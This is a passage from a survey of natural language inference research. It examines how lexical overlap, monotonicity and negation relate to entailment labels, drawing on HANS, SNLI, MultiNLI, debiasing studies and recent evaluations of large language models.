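The table shows what happens when an editor deletes one word. The first sentence and the last two are from McCoy and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Premise | Hypothesis after the deletion | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|
| Happy professors mentioned the lawyer. | Professors mentioned the lawyer. | Yes |
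| Every happy professor resigned. | Every professor resigned. | No |
| Every professor bought a red hat. | Every professor bought a hat. | Yes |
| No professor bought a red hat. | No professor bought a hat. | No |
| Probably a happy professor resigned. | Probably a professor resigned. | Yes |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | No |
| Certainly the lawyers resigned. | The lawyers resigned. | Yes |

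"Every" makes the noun next to it downward monotone but leaves the rest of the sentence upward monotone, so deleting an adjective preserves entailment only in the rest of the sentence. "No" makes both places downward monotone, so deleting an adjective from either can break the entailment. With "probably", deleting an adjective preserves entailment because the more general claim is at least as likely as the specific one. Deleting "probably" itself does not preserve entailment because it turns a guess into an assertion, but deleting "certainly" does.

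Overlap can favour the wrong answer in downward monotone positions. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, define word overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. The premise "I do not have any sugar" entails the hypothesis "I do not have any brown sugar", with an overlap of six words out of seven, or 86%. Swapping the two sentences raises the overlap to 100% but removes the entailment, since the speaker may have white sugar.

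### The number of shared words and what they mean

Lexical overlap can be either spurious or not spurious under the counterfactual criterion, and the pair with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" shows why.

| Hypothesis | Overlap | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. (original) | 100% | Entailment |
| The performer paid the physician. | 60% | Entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor. | 80% | Neutral |
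| The doctor paid the actor. | 100% | Not entailment |

Replacing "actor" and "doctor" with words that still describe the same people lowers the overlap by 40 points without changing the label, so overlap is spurious under this test. Without that restriction, replacing "actor" with "teacher" lowers the overlap by only 20 points but changes the label, so overlap matters under this second test. In the last row, the label changes although the overlap stays the same.

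These results are consistent once we separate the number of shared words from shared meaning, which here is whether both sentences describe the same people in the same roles in the same event. Shared meaning affects the label. It also raises the number of shared words, because people who describe one event twice usually reuse some words. The number of shared words does not itself affect the label, and the two are associated because shared meaning affects both.

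Replacing a word with a synonym changes the number of words the premise and hypothesis share but preserves their shared meaning, whereas replacing it freely changes the shared meaning and, as a side effect, the number of shared words. A verdict on "overlap" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the two an edit is supposed to change. The high probability of necessity that Joshi and colleagues estimated for overlap applies to shared meaning.

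A model has only the words to work from, but it doesn't have to infer meaning from the number of shared words. Readers use repeated words to match parts of the hypothesis to parts of the premise, while also keeping track of which words match and what role each one plays. A count leaves out that information. The association between count and label should hold outside crowdsourced data, since people everywhere reuse words when they repeat themselves. Even so, a model that relies on the count will fail whenever the hypothesis uses the premise's words in different roles.

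### A causal graph derived from a theory of meaning

Earlier causal graphs in this field depended on guesses about writers or readers. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) could instead take the graph from natural logic, a theory that derives entailments from monotonicity and from relations between words. They could do this for a small class of pairs in which the premise and hypothesis are identical except for one term, as in the sugar example.

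Two features determine the label. One is the monotonicity of the surrounding context, and the other is the relation between the two terms.

| Context | Hypothesis term is more general | Hypothesis term is more specific | Terms are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward monotone | Entailment | Not entailment | Not entailment |
| Downward monotone | Not entailment | Entailment | Not entailment |

In the graph, the context has an arrow to its monotonicity, and the pair of terms has an arrow to their relation. The monotonicity and the relation each have an arrow to the label. Overlap is not in the graph. Given the monotonicity and the relation, the number of shared words makes no difference to the label. This follows from the theory and does not require a survey of annotators.

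Rozanova and colleagues used the graph to design four kinds of edit. The examples below are invented, and all start from the premise "I do not have any sugar" and the hypothesis "I do not have any brown sugar", an entailment with 86% overlap.

| What changes | Edited pair | Overlap | Should the prediction change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, with different monotonicity | I bought some sugar. / I bought some brown sugar. | 80% | Yes |
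| Terms, with a different relation | I do not have any brown sugar. / I do not have any sugar. | 100% | Yes |
| Context, with the same monotonicity | We never sell sugar. / We never sell brown sugar. | 80% | No |
| Terms, with the same relation | I do not have any mammals. / I do not have any lions. | 83% | No |

For each kind of edit, they measured how often a model's prediction changed. Ideally, it would change 100% of the time for the first two kinds and 0% for the others. The last two kinds test whether a model's prediction depends on particular words that don't affect the label. A model could also make errors by relying on monotonicity alone, for instance by rejecting entailment in every downward monotone context.

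They compared several models similar to BERT and found that models with similar benchmark accuracy could behave very differently under these edits. Some high-scoring models had weaknesses that lower-scoring ones did not. They also found a bias towards upward monotone contexts and a tendency to ignore the effects of negation. A model with these faults would treat deletion as preserving entailment in every context.

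Their measure counts changes in prediction rather than correct answers. With two labels, a model that got every pair wrong would still change and keep its predictions exactly when it should, so readers need to consider the figures alongside accuracy. Using the graph also requires knowing how the terms are related, which is easy to settle for "lion" and "mammal" but harder for many words in ordinary arguments. Most NLI pairs also differ in more than one term.

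### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test whether models had learned to treat overlap as a guarantee of entailment. They tested three heuristics. Under the *lexical overlap* heuristic, a model predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis is made entirely of words from the premise. Under the *subsequence* heuristic, it does so whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and under the *constituent* heuristic, whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit within the premise. Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence has full lexical overlap.

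They had two reasons to expect models to learn these rules. Some models of the time made little or no use of word order, and few training examples contradicted the rules. In MultiNLI, 2,158 pairs with full overlap were entailments and only 261 were not. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise that was missing from the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could fit these by learning an exception for negation and keeping the overlap rule otherwise.

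For each of the three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, because a model could reject an implausible hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without using the premise. For templates that required a verb to take a particular kind of object or clause, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI with each relevant pattern.

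HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. If the judge helped the actor, it is unclear whether "The actor helped the judge" is neutral or a contradiction. The actor could also have helped the judge, but a speaker who knew that the help went both ways would probably have said so.

Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, all did well on its test set and on the HANS pairs that were entailments. On the HANS pairs that were not entailments, they usually scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT did best overall, but it averaged only about 12% across the 15 non-entailment templates.

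| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents advised the tourists. | 39% |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist resigned. | The scientist resigned. | 6% |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% |
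| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |
| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |

People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Workers on Mechanical Turk averaged 76%, compared with 92% in an earlier study of MultiNLI. The 76% excludes 105 of the 200 participants, whom McCoy and colleagues removed for missing at least one of ten easy control questions. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. Some of the sentences are known to mislead readers. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin.

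However, the workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). BERT's mistakes were nearly all false entailments, an imbalance that difficulty alone doesn't explain.

### Why the same models do well on other high-overlap pairs

Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with a second test of overlap, the pairs in MultiNLI's development set where more than 80% of the hypothesis's words were in the premise. They tested the same two models on both.

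| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

When lexical overlap is misleading, RoBERTa-large does little better than chance on HANS but has almost no trouble on MultiNLI. Joshi and colleagues think the difference comes from the constructions in HANS. To reject its false entailments, a model has to understand passives, words like "probably", and other constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. A low score on HANS may therefore mean that the model has not learned these constructions, rather than that it relies too much on overlap.

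Any test of a cue that interacts with its context has this difficulty. If overlap stays at 100% while the label changes, something else in the pair must change, and the model has to process that change correctly too. BERT's results support this explanation, since its accuracy ranges from 0% to 50% across individual templates that all have total overlap.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain why the models predict "entailment", though. A model that did not understand "probably" and had no other leaning would split its answers, but BERT predicts "entailment" nearly every time. The most plausible explanation is that BERT hasn't learned how the construction affects the meaning, so it relies on the shared words.

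McCoy and colleagues' retraining experiments fit this account. Adding 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MultiNLI, made BERT perform very well on HANS. When they left some templates out of the additional data, BERT still did well on the omitted sentences that began with adverbs. But it scored 0% on passive premises that entailed their hypotheses, apparently because the additional data still contained many passive premises that did not. BERT seems to have replaced one shortcut with another, labeling any pair with a passive premise as non-entailment.

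The two test sets also differ in overlap, which is 100% in HANS but starts at 80% in the MultiNLI subset. Joshi and colleagues don't separate this difference from unfamiliarity. Rajaee and colleagues' results suggest that it matters a lot. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI, tested them on SNLI, and grouped the SNLI pairs by overlap.

| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
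|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| 0% | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

On non-entailments written by people rather than generated from HANS's templates, BERT's accuracy is 83% when most of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise and 13% when all of them do. A single new word often makes a pair much easier. For example, if the premise has two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball and the hypothesis has two women doing the same, a model only needs to compare "men" with "women". When every word of the hypothesis is already in the premise, a false hypothesis can differ only in how the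 words are arranged or in what the writer left out. In one SNLI example, a young lady hugs an old man in the premise, and a young man hugs the old man in the hypothesis.

RoBERTa-base scored 48.2% on the non-entailments in HANS but 17.6% on the SNLI pairs with full overlap, so unusual constructions can't fully explain failures at full overlap.

Wrong labels in SNLI may partly explain why accuracy was only 17.6%. The percentages that Gururangan and colleagues reported imply that, among hypotheses made only from the premise's words, roughly 17,000 are labeled as entailed and fewer than 800 as neutral or contradictory. If 2% of the entailed hypotheses had been mislabeled, they would make up over 300 of the smaller group, and a good model's correct answers on them would be marked wrong. Even so, a good model would score far above 17.6%.

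### Low overlap and the opposite mistake

The lower rows of the table show a different error, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. When a pair shares few words, both models reject too many true entailments. BERT recognizes only 55.5% of the entailments with overlap between 0% and 20%. In one such pair, the premise describes several young people playing poker at a table, and the hypothesis describes "youthful human beings" gathered around a flat surface to play a card game.

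Rajaee and colleagues interpret the low accuracy as another spurious link between overlap and the label, but a lack of vocabulary could also explain it. A model that never used word overlap, but had not learned that poker is a card game, would label the hypothesis as unsupported. RoBERTa's higher accuracy on these entailments is compatible with either explanation. A researcher could distinguish the two by replacing words with synonyms that the model has been shown to recognize and checking whether its prediction still changes.

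HANS can't detect problems at low overlap because all its pairs have full overlap. Rajaee and colleagues tried three debiasing methods, and none helped much at low overlap. At full overlap, some of the improvement came from shifting errors from non-entailments to entailments. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS non-entailments from 29.3% to 62.2% but lowered it on entailments from 98.5% to 71.6%, so overall accuracy rose by only three points.

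(BERT's starting figure of 29.3% is more than twice the one Joshi and colleagues reported for the same type of model, so small differences between published HANS scores mean little.)

The preference for entailment seems to come from NLI training. Rajaee and colleagues report that BERT had no preference for a label at any level of overlap before this training, but that a few training examples were enough to produce one. Balancing those examples for overlap partly prevented it.

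Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested the effect of the training data more directly with a larger model, Llama-2-7B. They had one copy generate new NLI pairs and used them to train another. When they selected the pairs so that every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on the HANS non-entailments designed to test lexical overlap fell towards zero. Unselected synthetic pairs did not consistently have this effect. Full overlap was more common in them than in MultiNLI, but a similar share of the full-overlap pairs were entailments (about 92%, compared with 90% in MultiNLI).

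### Results from newer models

Large language models can do the task without training on MultiNLI. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI when given no examples. A BERT-base model that they trained on MultiNLI scored 52% on HANS. On HANS, GPT-4o did better than McCoy and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers but worse than the linguists. Several generations of models have appeared since GPT-4o, so current ones probably score above 82%.

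Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning, which specifies who did what to whom and so could help with the mistakes that HANS tests. The score on HANS rose to 87%, but the score on MultiNLI fell to 75%. The graphs made small differences between sentences more noticeable, and GPT-4o rejected entailment more often, including when entailment was the correct answer. A higher HANS score can therefore come from answering "entailment" less often, with no improvement in understanding.

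Newer models have more trouble when the words in the premise and hypothesis do not match. SEA-NLI, a benchmark on Southeast Asian cultures by Chomphooyod and colleagues, includes a "hard" set of pairs that were rewritten to be less predictable. On the English version, GPT-5.4's F1 score was 89.1 on the normal set and 77.5 on the hard set, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 89.7 to 74.9. F1 combines missed answers and false alarms on a scale up to 100. Chomphooyod and colleagues mostly attribute the drop to missing cultural knowledge. For example, a model has to know that "mee" means noodles to connect a premise about Hokkien mee with a hypothesis about noodles.

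Asking a model to reason step by step did not usually help. For one version of Gemma adapted to the region, it raised the number of English contradictions mislabelled as neutral from 145 to 214, and of entailments from 23 to 44. Chomphooyod and colleagues found that the model searched for matching keywords and chose "neutral" when there were none. This resembles the reverse bias in BERT.

Some of those neutral answers are defensible. In one case, the model had to judge whether people would wear scout uniforms to a Sunday ordination ceremony in Thailand. Chomphooyod and colleagues consider the pair a contradiction because this would be highly unusual. But SNLI's instructions require a contradiction to be definitely false, so a careful reader could well choose neutral.

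### Filtering overlap out of a benchmark

Chomphooyod and colleagues filtered pairs with both their word-based classifier and DeBERTa-v3, a strong general NLI model, and kept a pair only if both models got it wrong. Only 492 of 23,712 pairs passed the first of four rounds, and GPT-5.2 rewrote the rejected pairs between rounds.

The result was measured with a rule that uses only lexical overlap. The rule predicts "entailment" when overlap is high, "contradiction" when it is intermediate and "neutral" when it is low.

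| Pairs | F1 of the overlap-only rule |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | 56.95 |
| Normal set | 54.09 |
| Hard set | 39.66 |

The filters barely affected the rule on the normal set. Average overlap after filtering was still highest for entailments, at 0.41, compared with 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs. The larger fall on the hard set is difficult to interpret because its labels are unbalanced. A similar rule based on hypothesis length did better on the hard set (54.04) than on the normal set (39.02), which the researchers attribute to the hard set's excess of entailments.

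This kind of filtering removes legitimate entailments. The filters discard pairs that the word-based classifier and DeBERTa-v3 get right, even when they get them right because the inference is sound and easy. The instructions to GPT-5.2 also forbid creating entailments by replacing a general noun with a specific one, such as "animal" with "dog". That replacement produces an entailment only in a downward monotone context, so the reverse was presumably intended. Moving from "dog" to "animal" is one of the most basic inferences in the language.

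The pairs that remain may also be less clear. In one published example from the hard set, the speaker usually asks a street vendor for extra "crunchy greens" and ginger, and in the hypothesis she asks for extra cabbage and ginger. The pair is labelled entailment. Someone who knows these food carts may assume the greens are cabbage, but under strict logic the pair is neutral. Selecting pairs that two classifiers get wrong will favour cases like this, as well as labelling errors. However, native speakers checked every pair, with high agreement, and changed 8.89% of the labels.

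A test of cultural knowledge can reasonably leave out the easy entailments, but a general test of NLI needs them. Without them, it might not reveal that a model rejects every hypothesis resembling its premise.

Such a test could keep the easy entailments and add matching pairs with the opposite label. For example, "I have some brown sugar" entails "I have some sugar", but "I do not have any brown sugar" does not entail "I do not have any sugar", although overlap is 100% in both pairs. A model would learn from these two pairs alone that "not" means non-entailment, so the test also needs both pairs in reverse, with "brown" only in the hypothesis. When reversed, only the pair with "not" is an entailment. Across the four pairs, neither full overlap nor negation predicts the label by itself, and a model can label all of them correctly only by accounting for how "not" affects the rest of the sentence.

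## Negation words as evidence for contradiction

Across the four pairs about sugar, "not" does not predict the label, but in SNLI and MultiNLI it does. Gururangan and colleagues measured the link with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [*p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) *p*(label))]

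"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" ranks words by how strongly they are associated with each label, adding 100 to each count to keep very rare words from reaching the top by luck. The words most typical of contradictions still included "nobody" and "no" in SNLI, and "never", "no" and "nothing" in MultiNLI.

Most of these words are uncommon, though. "Nobody" strongly predicts contradiction, but it appears in only 0.1% of SNLI's contradictions. "No" appears in 1.2% of them, which is less often than "sleeping" (3.2%). A model could therefore identify few of SNLI's contradictions from negation words alone. The figures are higher in MultiNLI, at 7.6% for "no" and 5.0% for "never".

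SNLI has little negation. *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev et al., 2020) used an automatic detector to count sentences with negation in several kinds of English. It found negation in 23% to 30% of sentences in reviews, conversations and books, and in about 9% of sentences in Wikipedia. The rate was 23% in MultiNLI but 1.2% in SNLI, because captions mostly describe what is in a photo. MultiNLI therefore has about as much negation as ordinary English, so any artifact there lies in how the negations are distributed across the labels.

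That spread depends on who writes the sentences. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, has one part written by lay people and another by experts under a different protocol. The three words most strongly associated with contradiction were all negations in the lay part, compared with only one of the top three in the expert part. A list of three words is a crude measure, but the language and the task were the same in both parts.

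### What "not" means and what writers do with it

Word counts can't separate the effect of what "not" means from the effect of writers' habits, but a thought experiment helps.

Suppose a corpus has 300 pairs without any negation, 100 for each label. Someone picks 30 hypotheses at random under each label and puts "It is not true that" in front of them. The 30 entailed hypotheses become contradictions, since they now deny something that follows from the premise. The 30 contradictory ones become entailments, and the 30 neutral ones stay neutral, because a premise that doesn't settle whether a claim is true doesn't settle whether its negation is true either. Each label now has 30 negated hypotheses, so the presence of negation does not predict the label, even though adding it changed the label of 60 of the 90 pairs.

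The meaning of "not" therefore makes the word relevant to the label without making contradiction more likely. The association with contradiction comes from what people choose to negate. One SNLI premise describes an older man in a red cap painting the Golden Gate Bridge, and the worker who had to contradict it wrote "Nobody wears a cap". A sentence like that takes a few seconds to write. To write a true sentence with a negation, the worker would have had to think of something missing from the scene, and workers rarely had a reason to do that.

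Negation may also correlate with labels in text from other sources. People tend to deny what somebody might otherwise have believed, so negation in natural text will have its own uneven pattern, which need not favour contradiction.

### Removing the negation

In Joshi and colleagues' example about the differential, deleting "not" changes the label from contradiction to entailment. Blanking out the word would leave a reader unable to tell which of the two labels is right.

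Other pairs behave differently. The first and last rows of the table come from Joshi and colleagues, and the other rows are SNLI pairs that Hossain and colleagues discuss. The labels after the deletion follow from the sentences' ordinary meaning.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Label without the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time. | The differential will not grow. | Contradiction | Entailment |
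| A homeless man carries a sign that says "hungry". | The man does not have a home. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| A fighter jet plane is landed outside. | The fighter jet plane is not moving. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton. | A man is doing things with a baton. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The woman was happy. | The woman angrily remarked "This will not work!" | Contradiction | Contradiction |

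In the last two rows, the negation concerns something that doesn't decide the label. The man performs with a baton whether or not he has a shirt on, and the woman is angry whatever she says about the plan. (The jet is a weaker example than it looks. Hossain and colleagues note that a plane could have landed and still be taxiing.)

To find out how common each kind of pair is, Hossain and colleagues took 100 pairs with negation from each corpus and judged whether removing the negation would change the label. The table gives the share of pairs whose label would stay the same.

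| Corpus | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 38% | 24% | 93% | 48% |
| MultiNLI | 78% | 24% | 83% | 52% |

Among contradictions, dropping the negation changes the label 76% of the time in both corpora. This is close to the 0.8 probability of necessity that Joshi and colleagues estimated from 20 examples, and it comes from a different team and a larger sample. The percentages imply that roughly half the sampled pairs were contradictions, so each 76% figure is based on about 50 pairs and could easily be off by ten points. The neutral column matches the thought experiment, since a premise that doesn't settle a hypothesis doesn't settle its negation either.

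The 78% for entailments in MultiNLI needs careful interpretation, because whether a negation matters again depends on which edit one has in mind. In one of these pairs, the premise is that a broadcaster "still insists it's not commercial" and the hypothesis is that it "insists it is not commercial". Hossain and colleagues count both negations as unimportant, because a reader who ignored them both would still answer "entailment". But if an editor deleted only the second "not", the hypothesis would be that the broadcaster insists it is commercial, and the premise would no longer entail it.

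They also checked whether the phrase under negation had a counterpart in the other text, as "not have a home" does in "homeless". When there was a counterpart in MultiNLI, it was also negated in 67% of the entailments and under 3% of the contradictions. In SNLI, the shares were about 40% and zero. Negation in only one of the two texts is a much better sign of contradiction than the mere presence of negation, and a model has to read both texts to detect it.

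Removing a negation can therefore change the correct label, though many pairs keep their label. How often "not" appears under each label is a separate matter, and can be an artifact of how people wrote the corpus.

### The early stress tests

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first well-known test of negation in NLI. It added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. Because this statement is always true, adding it can't change what follows from the premise. The correct label therefore stays the same, and any change in a model's prediction is a fault.

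They tested six pre-BERT models, whose average accuracy fell from 70.5% to 47.2%, where guessing would give 33%. In another of their tests, which added "and true is true" instead, average accuracy fell to 53.3%. About three-quarters of the loss therefore occurred without any negation, which makes the first result weaker evidence about negation than it appears.

The errors also don't fit the usual explanation that models treat negation words as evidence for contradiction. Naik and colleagues found no increase in pairs wrongly labelled as contradictions. The additional errors were false "neutral" answers, probably because the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise. The negation stress test was therefore mostly another test of lexical overlap.

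The same paper's error analysis provides better evidence that the models misused negation. The researchers read 100 mistakes made by the best model and attributed 13% of them to a strong negation word that led the model to answer "contradiction". In one, the premise is that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* "dwindles", and the hypothesis is that the show is "no longer enthusiastically attended". The premise entails the hypothesis, but the model labeled the pair a contradiction. This method relies on a reader's guess about the cause of each mistake, and over a quarter of the mistakes had no obvious cause.

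Training on the distracting phrase helped only with that phrase. After retraining, one simple model's score rose from 51% to 69% on examples ending in "and false is not true", but it scored 49% when the ending was "green is not red".

Hossain and colleagues object that tests like this only require a model to ignore negation. They make the same objection to a 2019 experiment by Eric Wallace and collaborators, in which adding negation words to SNLI hypotheses cut accuracy on entailed and neutral pairs almost to zero. That result looks like a bias towards contradiction, but it is hard to interpret as a fault unless the added word preserves the hypothesis's meaning, and putting "nobody" at the front of a sentence may change it.

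For their own benchmark, they took 500 pairs from each of SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE and made three new versions of each pair by negating the main verb of the premise, of the hypothesis, or of both. People then labelled the 4,500 new pairs. Three of their examples show why no simple rule about "not" can predict the label.

| Original pair | Original label | Premise negated | Hypothesis negated | Both negated |
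|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lot upon which it is built had been vacant. / The lot had been vacant. | Entailment | Contradiction | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Two people are working on computers. / Two people are near the computers. | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Young man walking dog. / The man is walking his cat. | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Neutral |

Negating both sentences restores the entailment in the first pair but not in the second, because someone who isn't working on a computer may still be sitting near one. To label these pairs correctly, a model has to use the relation between the two unnegated claims as well as the position of the "not".

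Hossain and colleagues report that transformers trained on the original corpora struggled with the new pairs, and that further training on some of them didn't solve the problem for MultiNLI. The models date from 2020, so the result is of historical interest. Some of the labels are also disputable. One RTE pair is marked as an entailment although its premise says only that Tropical Storm Debby "is not blamed" for several deaths, while the hypothesis says that a tropical storm has not caused loss of life. Debby could have caused deaths without being blamed for them, and the hypothesis could refer to a different storm.

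### Eisenstein's toy grammar

As in the thought experiment, a word can affect the label without predicting it. Both properties can be calculated in Eisenstein's toy language of short reviews. In each review, the verb is either plain ("was") or negated ("wasn't"), and the adjective is either favourable ("delicious") or unfavourable ("disappointing"). A review is positive if it combines a plain verb with a favourable adjective or a negated verb with an unfavourable one, and negative otherwise.

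Two probabilities control how often people negate. In positive reviews the verb is plain with probability *b*₊, and in negative reviews with probability *b*₋. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the chance that a review with a negated verb is negative is

*P*(negative | negated verb) = (1 − *b*₋) / [(1 − *b*₊) + (1 − *b*₋)]

Let *b*₊ be 0.9 and *b*₋ be 0.6. For 100 reviews of each kind, the expected counts are:

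| Sentence | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious. | 90 | 0 |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing. | 10 | 0 |
| The pizza was disappointing. | 0 | 60 |
| The pizza wasn't delicious. | 0 | 40 |

Of the 50 reviews with "wasn't", 40 (80%) are negative because these reviewers write "wasn't delicious" more often than "wasn't disappointing", not because of what "wasn't" means. SNLI's figures similarly reflect how readily workers negate a caption. The adjectives are informative too, since 69% of reviews with "delicious" are positive and 86% of those with "disappointing" are negative.

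If both probabilities are instead 0.5, each of the four sentences appears in 50 reviews. Half the reviews with "wasn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious". No single word helps predict the sentiment, so the data satisfy single-feature independence. But changing "wasn't" to "was" still reverses a review's sentiment, and so does swapping the adjective. Single-feature independence therefore doesn't imply label invariance.

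The reverse implication also fails, because a feature can be informative even when the label is invariant to it. Suppose these reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive.

Eisenstein treats the two criteria as complementary. A cue like "pizza" fails single-feature independence but doesn't affect the label, and he thinks dataset cleanup should focus on such cues. He also expects a grammar's frequencies to change between settings more readily than its word meanings. If *b*₊ and *b*₋ change, a model that has learned "wasn't means negative, 80% of the time" will do worse, but one that has learned that "wasn't" reverses the adjective will not.

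### Why suspect "not" more than "delicious"?

The toy grammar treats verb and adjective alike. If *b*₊ and *b*₋ are both 0.9, the verb is uninformative and the adjective predicts the sentiment correctly 90% of the time. If *b*₊ is 0.9 and *b*₋ is 0.1, the adjective is uninformative and the verb predicts the sentiment correctly 90% of the time. A researcher could resample the data to produce either result. In both cases, changing either word reverses the sentiment, so neither criterion gives a reason to prefer one dataset to the other.

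Most people would still say that "delicious" should carry the sentiment and "wasn't" should only reverse it. Eisenstein suggests that each word should directly inform only a few labels. "Delicious" bears directly on judging reviews, but hardly at all on detecting contradictions, identifying a writer's political position or checking claims. If "not" were directly linked to a label in every one of these tasks, programs would need a separate association for each, whereas a single rule that "not" reverses what follows would work for them all.

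Eisenstein's idea is an attractive reason for wanting a model to represent negation as an operation on other words, but it works less well as a test for spurious cues. The result depends on which tasks one includes, and a task such as finding the negated part of a sentence would make "not" directly informative by design. "Good" is relevant to a great many labels, and nobody wants to remove it. The test would also pass "sleeping", which is relevant to very few tasks but is one of the clearest artifacts in SNLI. Eisenstein offers the idea in two sentences and doesn't claim to have worked it out.

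Other researchers, by contrast, including Feder and colleagues, list negation in NLI as a standard example of a spurious correlation. They require a factor that is informative about both the text and the label in the training data, and whose link with the label isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere. Crowdworkers' habits in writing contradictions seem to meet both conditions.

However, the same paper makes an exception that appears to cover "not". The word "boring" may count more against a book than against a kitchen appliance, so its correlation with the label varies by domain. Feder and colleagues say this correlation is not spurious, because "boring" directly affects whether a review is negative. By that reasoning, "not" isn't spurious either, since it directly affects whether "The differential will grow" follows from the premise.

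The conflict mostly disappears if "negation" in their list refers to the workers' habit rather than the word. Both sides can accept that the label of a particular pair often depends on "not", and that the proportion of negated hypotheses that are contradictions depends on who wrote them. Neither side wants a model to rely on that proportion. Eisenstein co-wrote both papers, which also suggests that the positions are closer than they sound.

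Calling a negation word itself spurious does some harm in training, because it invites people to make models invariant to negation, and those models would give wrong answers wherever "not" changes the label. Deleting the contradictions that contain negation words isn't a good remedy either. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which is a new artifact in the opposite direction. They would rather balance such words across the labels.

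### Negation in models of 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks mostly test whether a model applies negation correctly, not whether it is more likely to predict contradiction when a hypothesis contains "not". Results vary widely with the form of the problem.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from generalizations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Most models that scored above 90% overall also handled the patterns with negation reliably. GPT-4o was an exception, scoring at or below chance on three of these patterns when given no worked examples. Weaker models were erratic but did not share a difficulty with negation.

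The wording of a negation can affect a model's accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), models judged inferences about what is probable or possible, and their accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as a separate "not". This difference is a fault when the two forms are equivalent, as with "impossible" and "not possible". The case of "unlikely" and "not likely" is less clear, because an event with an even chance is not likely, but it isn't unlikely either.

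The word "not" has more than one precise meaning, which is a harder problem. Many computer systems treat a statement as false if they can't prove it, so a timetable that lists no noon train implies that there isn't one. Under SNLI's stricter convention, a caption that doesn't mention a dog doesn't entail that there is no dog. Logicians also disagree about circular rules. Suppose a café opens if the bar does not, and the bar opens if the café does not. One approach leaves it undefined whether either place opens, while another accepts two possible situations, each with one place open.

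In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow whichever reading they are told to use. They generated small logic programs, used standard solvers to find the correct answers under four readings, and translated the programs into English.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two frontier models | 100% on the main set |
| o4-mini | Near-perfect, but 81% on "undefined" under one reading |
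| Strongest open-source model | 59% to 74%, depending on the reading |
| Weakest open-source model | 31% to 67%, depending on the reading |

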